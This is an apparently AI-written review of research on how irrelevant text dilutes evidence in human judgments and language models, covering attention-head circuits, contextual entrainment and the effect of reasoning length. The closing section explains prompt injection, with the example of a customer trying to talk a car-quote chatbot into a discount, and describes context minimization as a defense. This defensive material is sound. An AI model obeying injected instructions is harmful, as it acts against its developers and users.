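Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that the changes useless text caused on individual questions were uncorrelated between models, with an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The 10% of questions that suffered most in one model overlapped with those in another only slightly more than chance would predict. If useless text weakened evidence in a general way, the same questions should suffer most in every model, namely those on which the evidence is barely sufficient.

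Each model has its own fragile questions, and knowing them is almost no help in predicting which questions will trouble another model. Noisy measurements are not hiding a real correlation between models. When the researchers split each model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half predicted those in the other well, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

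For distracting passages, by contrast, Amiraz and colleagues found high correlations between models, which means that the same passages tended to mislead all of them. The two results are compatible because one concerns passages and the other concerns questions. A passage that names a plausible wrong movie misleads through its content, so it is likely to mislead many models, whereas random letters have no meaning, so their effect must depend on the details of each model.

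Even 10 tokens of random letters changed some answers. Longer contexts generally changed more answers, but different ones. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 tokens and of 10,000 tokens on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.08. Under the averaging model, more useless text should instead push the same judgments further in the same direction.

A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its answers would change, but not whether they would get better or worse. Ambiguous wording predicted neither. It is therefore hard to know in advance which answers are at risk, although asking the same question several times would reveal some of the uncertain ones.

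### Choices that change while stated probabilities do not

Irrelevant material can also change what a model recommends without much change in the beliefs it reports. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, adapted a human investment experiment for eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In each round, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model was not told which kind it had, but it was shown the stock's result after every choice.

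Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that the stock is good after n results, k of which were $10:

probability of a good stock = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

After two good results out of three, this is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. The model should still choose the bond to maximize its expected payoff, because the stock is worth more than $3 on average only if the probability is above 80%.

Before each choice, the models saw a picture of something such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The models were told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock more often after cheerful pictures. Zheng puts the difference between the most negative and the most positive pictures at 16.8 percentage points. But the pictures had almost no effect on the models' estimates of the probability that the stock was good,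 which stayed close to the correct values.

Cheerful pictures made the stock more popular with the models by a similar amount whether it was probably good or probably bad. If the pictures had diluted the evidence, they should have made the models favor a good-looking stock less and a bad-looking one more. The effect resembles Kieren and Weber's finding that the tone of uninformative signals moves people's beliefs up or down.

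The evidence that pictures affect models' choices but not their beliefs has limits. Models gave their probabilities at the end of each round, after they had chosen and seen the stock's result, so the picture was further back in the context. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on it. The models' choices also departed from their stated probabilities without any pictures, so irrelevant material did not cause the whole gap. The newer GPT-5 models were less affected by the pictures, and their choices matched their stated probabilities better.

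The models stated probabilities that were slightly too high when the correct probability was low and slightly too low when it was high. But they did so after negative, neutral and positive pictures alike, so this looks more like the conservatism people show in experiments with beads than like dilution.

### What accuracy cannot show

Supporters of the dilution view can reply that most of these experiments could not have detected dilution, because they recorded only whether answers were right. Arithmetic problems also have no neutral answer to move toward, and questions about movies have one only if the model is allowed to decline to answer.

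Even asking each question 20 times would often miss a large dilution. The weakening that Wang and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving aside the model's shift toward "no," would lower a probability of 99.9% only to about 98%. A model that answers correctly 98% of the time has a two-in-three chance of being right all 20 times.

Researchers using finer measures have sometimes found that irrelevant context moves models toward doubt. Watanabe and colleagues found that a useless sentence made a medical description look less sufficient. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the right next word in most of the models it covers, but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions. That drop is weak evidence of doubt by itself, because the scores of the wrong words may have fallen too.

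The reply does not account for all the evidence. For some small models, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used a graded measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option, instead of counting right answers. The questions had four options, so the neutral value is 25%. Without irrelevant text, one version of Google's Gemma 4 gave the right option an average probability of 78.5%. A general pull toward 25% should have clearly lowered that average. With irrelevant text, it fell by only 0.1 percentage points, although the probability for individual questions moved by 8.4 points on average. The gains and losses were almost equal, as they would be if the text disturbed the model without pulling it toward 25%.

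Qwen3.5-9B behaved more as the dilution view predicts. Its average probability for the right option fell 4.5 points from 73.8%. On individual questions, that probability changed by an average of 6.3 points in either direction, so about 86% of the total change was downward. But the published figures do not show whether the lost probability spread over the three wrong options, as dilution requires, or went to just one of them.

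## How irrelevant words reach a model's answer

Behavior alone can't show whether people and models err for the same reason. With models, researchers can also record every number the model computes, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Kukreja and colleagues did this to find out why adding "Computers are useful" lowers the score a model gives "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is." They traced the effect in five open models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. The oldest, GPT-2 XL, is from 2019.

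### How a model arrives at the next word

For each token in its context, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first the list represents only the token itself, and each layer then adds information to it.

Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A head gives each token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then computes a weighted average:

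output = weight₁ × information from token 1 + weight₂ × information from token 2 + …

The head adds this output to the stream of the token it is processing. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Other components, called MLPs, process one token at a time and add associated information to its stream. For example, they add facts about Germany to the stream of "Germany."

After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into logits, the scores of all possible next words. Because each head adds its output to the stream, researchers can estimate how much that head directly raised or lowered the logit of "Berlin."

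### From "Computers" to "Berlin"

The sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, which is hard to explain because it doesn't suggest any other capital.

The sentence does not seem to stop the model from retrieving facts about Germany. Kukreja and colleagues measured how strongly the MLPs added words associated with the subject of a question, compared with words associated with another subject. Irrelevant text barely changed this measure. The MLPs also added associated words to the streams of irrelevant tokens such as "Computers," so the model retrieves information about both the subject and the irrelevant text.

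Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence into the stream of the last token, where the model computes its answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the information at one token with information from a different word, without changing the heads' weights. The heads' output shifted toward the new word.

Other heads, in the middle layers, give weight to possible answers. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their weight to the right answer when the context contained it in a matching sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated text. The model is therefore fairly good at not treating the sentence about computers as a source of answers, but "Berlin" still loses support.

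To find where the support is lost, the researchers gave every head a score:

intrusion score = average of (weight on the irrelevant text × loss of direct support for the right answer)

A head whose support for the right answer did not fall gets a loss of zero. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads. The information these heads took from the irrelevant text raised the model's scores for words in that text but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support because the heads contributed less from the question itself. So "Computers" weakens these heads' support for "Berlin" without counting as evidence against it.

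The researchers used the loss of support to choose the heads, so their method partly explains why those heads show it, although they also checked it on new questions. The rise of the irrelevant words is more informative because they did not use it to choose the heads.

These heads also explain much more of the loss in some models than in others. Replacing the output of the top twenty with their output from a prompt without the irrelevant text reversed 93% of the drop in the right answer's logit in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia-6.9B. It reversed only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B, so most of the loss in those two models has other causes.

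### Undoing the damage

Kukreja and colleagues also tried larger and smaller repairs:

| Repair | Loss recovered | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last token's whole stream, near the end of the model, with its clean counterpart | 97.6% of lost accuracy | Needs a second run without the irrelevant text |
| Stop about ten intrusion heads from using the context | 57% of lost accuracy | Needs access to the model's internals, and someone must mark which text is context |
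| Replace the output of all attention heads in the middle third of the model with its clean counterpart | 41–90% of the right answer's lost logit | Needs a second run, and removes 45–87% of the benefit of helpful text |

The accuracy figures are averages over four tasks: two sets of math problems with irrelevant facts, general questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and medical questions with extra research abstracts.

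The 97.6% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers replaced the stream at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. By then, a run without the irrelevant text has nearly finished computing its answer, and copying that answer over should work whatever caused the damage. They tried only this repair on larger models, which had up to 72 billion parameters. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on math problems from 84% to 93%, slightly above the 90% the model reached without irrelevant text.

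We learn more from the ten-head repair, because it changes about 1% of the heads and needs no clean run. The researchers chose the heads once for each model, using simple factual questions, and the same heads worked on the other tasks. When they repeated the search on each task, at least nine of the ten heads were the same. But the benefit varied. Eight extra paragraphs cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the general questions from 68% to 18%, and the repair raised it to 47%. Four extra paragraphs cut accuracy from 68% to 44%, and the repair made no difference. The average recovery also depends on which conditions it includes. For the medical questions, it is 63% in the main result but 45% when limited to conditions with results for every repair.

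It is also unclear whether this repair works by restoring support for the right answer. On factual questions like the one about Germany, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.45 on average, and the repair raised it by only 0.009. The repair may help with longer tasks in some other way, for example by reducing the copying of irrelevant words.

The middle-layer repair shows that the useful and harmful effects of context can overlap closely. (Qwen2.5-7B is outside both ranges in the table. It lost 33% of the benefit of helpful text, and short irrelevant sentences raised its right answer's logit even before the repair.) The researchers also tried stopping the same middle-layer heads from taking information directly from the irrelevant text, but this raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Most of the damage therefore probably reaches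 these heads indirectly, through streams that the irrelevant text has already changed.

### Words that become more likely because they appeared

Language models tend to favor words that have already appeared in the context, whether or not they are relevant. *Llama See, Llama Do*, which named this tendency contextual entrainment, reports that even one random word in the context, such as "Promotion," became a more probable answer to an unrelated question. The probability of words from the context could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even a hundredfold rise from 1 in 1,000 gives only 10%, so a copied word will rarely displace an answer to which the model gives a high probability.

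Entrainment has no obvious counterpart in the human experiments. Someone who reads that Robert plays tennis does not become more likely to answer "tennis" when asked for his grade average. The researchers who coined the term also say it implies no resemblance to human cognition.

The researchers found 36 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that produce much of the effect for questions about capitals. The distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next words when the prompt had no distracting text, and about 38th when it did. When the researchers kept the text but turned off the 36 heads, the word ranked about 1,290th. The right answer ranked first in all three cases.

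The heads differed from one type of question to another, which suggested that each type has its own mechanism. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap between types. They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is," and measured harm by how much the first sentence reduced the lead of "Beijing" over "Tokyo." A search across 19 types of question found 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 75 of which also turned up in searches on single types. In cases where the first sentence had clearly done harm, turning off all 80 heads more than restored the lost lead on average.

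None of the 36 heads is among the top twenty intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues found in the same model. This is only weak evidence that copying and the loss of support are separate, because two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time.

### Copying in larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a formula in which *N* is the number of parameters:

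entrainment = a × Nᵇ

Larger models were less affected by false statements about the answer but more affected by random words. The value of b, which is positive when larger models copy more, was −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words. A false statement raised the logit of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word in the context raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Random words barely changed the right answer's logit, which rose by 0.10 in the smallest model and fell by 0.21 in the largest.

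Tests of whole sentences in newer and larger models gave different results. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave the models an opinion on one subject, such as immigrants as neighbors, and asked about another, such as the importance of family. They measured how much the context raised the opinion's probability as an answer, using the average log probability per token. The increase was 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 in the largest they tested.

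But the opinion increasingly affected answers that did not repeat it. In the same models, its effect on a relevant supportive answer rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models copy the exact words less but use the topic and style more. This may explain part of the disagreement with *Better and Worse with Scale*, since random words have no topic or style. However, that study also found slightly more copying from true, irrelevant statements as models grew, so the two results conflict. The two studies used different models and measures, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

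Turning off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved entrainment in the six models where Liu and Chu tried it. Training models to follow instructions also helped. A true statement about something else of the same kind, such as which country another city is in, cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 35 percentage points before this training and by 6 points after it. Much of the circuit evidence comes from models without this training, so it may exaggerate how much irrelevant text affects a chatbot.

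### Averaging inside the model

The way attention heads weight text closely resembles the averaging account of dilution in human judgment, more than any other mechanism resembles a human explanation. In both, the weights add up to 1, so irrelevant text can gain weight in a head only if something else loses it.

But a head can take this weight from a marker at the start of the text, which gets much of the weight in many heads and has little effect on the answer. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the question and 40% to the marker, and irrelevant text then takes 25% of the total. If all of that comes from the marker, the question keeps its 60%. If both lose weight in proportion, the question drops to 45%, and the head's support for the answer could fall by a quarter.

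Kukreja and colleagues measured where the weight came from in a set of twenty intrusion heads per model. This table shows the average changes after a short irrelevant sentence, in percentage points:

| Model | Irrelevant text | Start marker | Words stating the relation, such as "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9 | −8 | −1 |
| Mistral-7B | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +14 | −9 | −3 |
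| Qwen2.5-7B | +23 | −9 | −9 |
| GPT-2 XL | +25 | −11 | −9 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, nearly all the weight came from the marker, so the question lost little or no weight. The averaging explanation fits GPT-2 XL better, where the heads' support for the right answer fell mainly because they contributed less from the words naming the subject and the relation.

Another experiment tested averaging more directly. The researchers left the irrelevant text's contribution in place but raised everything else to the strength it would have had if that text had taken no weight. If a head gives irrelevant text a quarter of its weight, this means multiplying the rest of its output by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. After a short irrelevant sentence, this raised the right answer's probability in four of the five models, but only by about 4% of its previous value in GPT-2 XL and by less than 2% in the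 other three. It had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

Averaging therefore happens inside models and does some harm, but it seems to explain little of the loss in these heads. It could matter more across the whole model, since every head averages and the experiment changed only twenty.

The heads' outputs are then added together, so the model as a whole doesn't simply average its evidence. Hotaling and colleagues similarly found that neither averaging nor optimal combination alone could explain how people judged faces. The similarity is limited, though, because their participants seemed to switch between the halves of a face over time, while an attention head weights all the tokens at once.

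The irrelevant text in these experiments adds support for the words it contains, whereas the averaging account gives a useless item a neutral value. Averaging in this text therefore does not by itself pull the answer toward a midpoint.

### Resemblance and doubt

According to the similarity explanation, dilution happens because irrelevant details make a person a poorer match for a type. Models also do something like matching. When a question asked for a capital, the attention heads that give weight to possible answers responded strongly to any city, even if the surrounding sentence was about something else.

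But this matching seems to keep irrelevant text out of the answer. These heads give the sentence about computers little weight because it contains nothing that resembles a capital. The sentence also doesn't seem to make Germany a less typical country to the model, since the model's associations with Germany hardly change.

If resemblance causes the loss, the subject of the irrelevant text should also matter. Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant text about physics, another country's geography, and a different fact about the same country. All three lowered the right answer's logit. In Fein and Hilton's earlier studies of people, by contrast, plainly irrelevant details hardly diluted stereotypes.

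Another explanation for the human effect is that people keep a separate count of evidence that favors neither answer, which would move their judgments toward neutral more directly. In one version of the pixel task in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, the share of high-confidence answers fell from 62% with no white pixels to 29% when half the pixels were white.

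Nothing in the circuits found so far resembles such a count. However, researchers were looking for heads that copied words or reduced support for the right answer, and the prompts had no neutral option, so they could have missed a mechanism for general doubt.

### Whether less support for "Berlin" means movement toward neutral

Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the right answer's lead over its strongest rival is more informative than its logit alone. Kukreja and colleagues report both for their factual questions:

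| Model | Right answer's logit, short text | Lead over best rival, short text | Right answer's logit, long text | Lead over best rival, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

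The short text was a sentence of about 12 tokens, and the long text was a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B starts with a lead of 3, so the right answer is about 20 times as probable as its best rival. The short text lowers the right answer's logit by 1.45, but it also lowers the rival's, so the lead shrinks by only 0.28 and the right answer is still about 15 times as probable. If the rival's logit had stayed the same, the ratio would have dropped to about 5. Most of the drop in the right answer's logit therefore doesn't weaken it relative to its rival. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short text even increased the lead.

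Longer text did more harm. In all five models, it reduced the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, cutting the ratio between the two to 28–48% of its earlier value.

The lost probability may go to a single wrong word instead of spreading over many cities, so even this is not necessarily movement toward neutral. The intrusion heads favor the irrelevant words. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, irrelevant text raised these heads' support for the words it contained by 0.14 to 0.29 and changed their support for other possible answers by less than 0.05.

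When Wang and colleagues put an unrelated sentence before the question, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B moved toward an even split between "yes" and "no". This is the closest behavioral match to human dilution, but its mechanism is unknown because nobody has yet traced which attention heads produce the change.

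## Whether thinking harder reduces the effect

One might expect people to dilute evidence less when they think harder about it. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, they diluted it more.

All 160 students in the experiment predicted Robert's grade average and judged how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient named David was a child abuser. Before they read anything, half learned that the researchers would later interview them about the kinds of information people use to form impressions, and they signed a form allowing a tape recording. The other half learned that nobody, not even the experimenter, would know how they had answered.

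The good evidence about David was either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The useless details included his IQ of 110, a back injury from skiing and a liking for jokes. Students rated David from 1 to 11, with 6 meaning that he was no more or less likely to be an abuser than anyone else. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral value, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 for David:

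| Prediction | Students' expectation | Good evidence only | With useless details | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's grades | Privacy | 0.575 | 0.315 | 45% |
| Robert's grades | Interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| David | Privacy | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| David | Interview | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Expecting an interview significantly increased dilution in both cases. But each average comes from only 20 students, and Highhouse and colleagues failed to replicate the result on the grade task, which suggests that the true effect may be much smaller.

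### What the interview changed

The other results are evidence against the idea that students who expected an interview were simply avoiding extreme predictions because these are harder to defend. These students were no more moderate than the rest when they saw only good evidence. They were more extreme when they had several good reasons for the same conclusion about David, at 3.65 points from the middle compared with 2.65.

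They also treated trivia almost as if it contradicted the good evidence. Their grade predictions were 0.11 points from the average when they had trivia and 0.075 points from it when they had conflicting facts.

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that expecting an interview made students think in a more complex way. Before each prediction, students had five minutes to write down their thoughts, and two coders scored these notes for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A student who saw only one theme, such as that Robert does nothing but study, scored 1, one who saw several sides scored 3, and one who connected them scored 5 or more. Among students given useless details, expecting an interview raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.10 for Robert and from 1.60 to 2.10 for David.

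The evidence that complex thinking causes the extra dilution is only partial. Among students given useless details, those who thought in more complex ways made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 for both Robert and David. But when the researchers controlled for complexity, the link between expecting an interview and making moderate predictions weakened without disappearing. The correlation went from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David. Among students who expected privacy, complexity had no clear connection with dilution. Another reason for doubt is that one of the two coders knew the hypothesis.

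The notes do show some of the extra thinking. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his occasional tennis as a sign of energy, which would help them. Both had been told that the information might not be useful. Such interpretations can't easily explain so large a shift toward the average, because some would raise the predicted grades and others would lower them. Tetlock and Boettger think that the more students worked these details into their picture of Robert, the less he resembled a typical good or bad student.

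### Auditors under pressure

Studies of professional auditors did not find that accountability increases dilution. *Accountability, the Dilution Effect, and Conservatism in Auditors' Fraud Judgments* (Hoffman and Patton, 1997) found dilution whether or not auditors had to account for their judgments. *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* (Glover, 1997) also found that accountability made no difference, but time pressure reduced dilution.

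Auditors may be a special case. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), accountability is already a prominent feature of their work, so adding a little more in an experiment may not change much. The result for time pressure fits better with the students' behavior. Auditors with less time to think were less affected by useless details, perhaps because they focused on the useful ones.

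Experience may reduce the dilution effect even though effort does not. *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) cites a 1999 study in which audit managers and partners showed less dilution than lower-ranked auditors.

### Sorting, removing and considering the opposite

People can know that a detail is useless and still let it affect their judgment. In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier found that telling participants to distinguish useful items from useless ones did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before judging.

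The conversational explanation has trouble accounting for this result, because someone who has just classified Robert's tennis as useless has little reason to treat it as a hint. The result is also hard to reconcile with Igou and Bless's experiment, in which a warning that some information might be irrelevant was enough to reduce the effect. Kemmelmeier prefers a perceptual explanation, which would mean that useless items have an effect as long as people can see them.

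*The Effects of Information Type and Thinking Purpose on Dilution Effect* (孫 and 李 [Sun and Li], 2004) reports a Taiwanese experiment on whether people's purpose in thinking affects dilution. Participants had one of five purposes or none. Three of the purposes were to consider the opposite conclusion, to explain their judgment to others, and to be unbiased. The other two concerned their own values and the impression they would make. Only considering the opposite conclusion removed dilution.

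Sun and Li think that the opposite conclusion gave people a second reference point, which they used to correct their judgment. If so, people may not have learned to ignore the useless details. Thinking about the opposite may have made their predictions more extreme by about as much as the details made them more moderate, and the two effects might not cancel out in another task.

### More reasoning in models

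More reasoning usually helps models. In Watanabe and colleagues' medical comparisons, it removed most of the shift that useless text caused, although Claude Opus 4.5 still showed some shift when the text was longer. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put random letters before questions, even low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4's predictions flip much less often, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions.

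A high effort setting allows a model to reason for longer, but the model still decides when to stop, and irrelevant text can make it stop sooner. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 olympiad-level math problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. All five reasoned less and solved fewer problems after the plays:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Reduction in reasoning |
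|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 21% |

The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. When the researchers read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks that the plays were irrelevant. The model mostly cut back on checking its answers. On a set of easier math problems, its reasoning averaged 3,421 tokens without the plays and 2,375 with them, but it reached its first possible answer only 99 tokens sooner, so about 90% of the reduction came after that point.

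To confirm that the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the irrelevant text.

The irrelevant text also made the model report more confidence, and this overconfidence led it to stop too soon. The researchers showed the model partial solutions that it had written without any irrelevant text. It gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of them when the prompt contained nothing else, and to 90% when the prompt also contained 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The rise was smaller, from 86% to 90%, when the model gave its confidence as a number. Dilution would have made the model less confident, as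 it did Tetlock and Boettger's students.

### Whether a model can make up the lost reasoning

Telling the models to reason as thoroughly as possible did not solve the problem. gpt-oss-120b wrote more in both conditions, but the plays still cut its reasoning by 51%. With the instruction, accuracy after the plays fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b, but rose from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B.

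Rodionov and colleagues also added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" after two models had finished, to make them continue. With the plays still in the prompt, this raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy to only 68.3%. Removing the plays before the check raised it to 71.8%, nearly as high as if they had never been there. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them. Irrelevant text therefore seems to make checks less effective as well as less common.

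After extra training on problems with irrelevant text, a small model reasoned at nearly its usual length when given such text, but it still lost some accuracy. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Afterwards, they shortened its reasoning by only 2% but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points.

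Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy, either. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning shrank by 74%, the largest reduction in the study, on graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated problem in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell by less than 1 point. When the researchers grouped math problems by difficulty for two other models, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

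### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

In other tasks, models do worse when they reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added up to five distractors, and then asked how many fruits they had. The distractors were either statements about probabilities or pieces of code.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. When models answered incorrectly, their reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractors, apparently in an attempt to use everything in the prompt.

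The researchers gave models different reasoning budgets. They also had models answer each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. This comparison showed the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractors. But a model may write more because it is already confused, and changing R1's budget did not produce the same drop. The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell with longer reasoning under both methods.

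Another of their tasks closely resembles the one about Robert. Models predicted real students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the grades, while several other facts had little or none. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate.

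This is the closest parallel to the students who found meaning in Robert's tennis. However, Gema and colleagues measured the size of the errors, not whether predictions moved toward the average. Sleep and stress are much more likely than tennis to affect grades, so a model with no data could reasonably give them some weight.

In the grade task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with a larger reasoning budget, but Qwen3-32B improved and o3 showed no clear trend. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the length of the reasoning made little difference to most models. Models also stayed accurate on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, even when they reasoned at length.

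### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced the ones that Gema and colleagues tested. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when prompts contained distractors. But the models it tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, were also from 2025. The finding is also a correlation across answers of different lengths, so it doesn't show that the length caused the errors.

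Experiments that control how much newer models reason are more encouraging. At maximum effort, GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes in the medical comparisons, with or without useless text. The extra check in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment slightly improved both models even with the plays still in the prompt. But more reasoning didn't prevent every kind of error in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment, where GPT-5.4 at high effort rarely made calculation errors after random letters but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

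None of these newer tests used distractors as tempting as probability statements in a counting question. Longer reasoning therefore seems to hurt only particular models on particular tasks, but the fruit and grade tasks would have to be repeated on current models to find out whether the harm persists.

### Why the comparison with people is uneven

The experiments on people and models changed different things, so they don't simply show that thinking harder makes people worse and models better. Tetlock and Boettger's students all had the same five minutes and wrote down their thoughts. The interview gave half of them a different motive, to have something to say to the researchers who had supplied the details. A student who ignored most of the description might have seemed careless. Raising a model's reasoning effort lets it write more but doesn't change who it is writing for.

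Time pressure is a closer human equivalent of low reasoning effort. It reduced dilution in auditors, whereas models without reasoning were more affected by useless text. This may be because a person in a hurry can skip the useless details, while a model processes its whole context however little it reasons afterwards.

The tasks differ too. Watanabe and colleagues put the scoring rules in the prompt, so a model that reasons can check each fact against them and find that a drug allergy earns no points. Robert's description came with no such rules, and students who thought longer about his tennis had more chances to invent a use for it. When Gema and colleagues gave models example grades, the models had something to check against, which may be why longer reasoning did little harm. The fruit question doesn't fit this explanation, because Claude Opus 4 needed no rules or examples to count two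 fruits.

The random letters given to models may also have been easier to ignore than details such as Robert's tennis, because they are harder to connect with the judgment being made. Tetlock and Boettger predicted that dilution would disappear if the added facts were so remote that nobody could connect them with Robert's grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter. In another experiment, Sun and Li found no dilution from details that were both untypical of the person and of little use for judging people in general.

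A fairer comparison would give people and models the same task, such as the urns with known probabilities, and vary the time to think separately from the need to justify the answer. For models, that would mean keeping the amount of reasoning the same and telling only some of them that an expert will question their answer.

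## The case for cutting context as a safety measure

Kemmelmeier's participants let useless items weaken the effect of good evidence even after identifying those items, and stopped only when they removed them before judging. Albertazzi and colleagues' participants also moved their estimates much less when they saw a message that there was nothing new in place of each useless clue. If people and models can't reliably ignore irrelevant text, the obvious remedy is to remove it before they see it.

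Context minimization means keeping unneeded text out of a language model's context, or removing text once the task no longer needs it. Developers may do this to block hostile instructions from someone trying to misuse the system, to remove cues that could bias a judgment, such as an earlier reviewer's verdict, or to clear harmless clutter, such as the log of a program that ran without errors. Evidence that minimization achieves one of these purposes does not establish that it achieves the others, though people often merge the three.

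An attacker can keep rewording hostile instructions until they work, so a measure that blocks 95% of a fixed set of examples may still fail in use. A reviewer's verdict is usually honest and may be right, so removing it can lose useful information. The verdict may also be a single sentence, in which case deleting 10,000 tokens of logs would not remove it. Harmless clutter contains no attack or opinion, so the case for deleting it depends on whether models do measurably worse when it is there.

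### Hostile instructions

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone puts into text a model will read, hoping that the model will follow it against the wishes of the system's developer or user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that such instructions can do little harm even if the model follows them. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

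One of the six is the context-minimization pattern, which protects mainly against instructions in the user's own request. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system handles the request in four steps:

1. The model turns the request into a database query, such as a search for the latest offers.
2. The system runs the query.
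3. The system deletes the customer's request from the context.
4. The model writes a reply from the query results.

The customer's wording can't directly affect the reply, because the model no longer has it when writing. Unlike a warning to ignore suspicious text, this protection doesn't require the model to recognize such text. The argument for it is based on which text can influence the reply, not on measured error rates.

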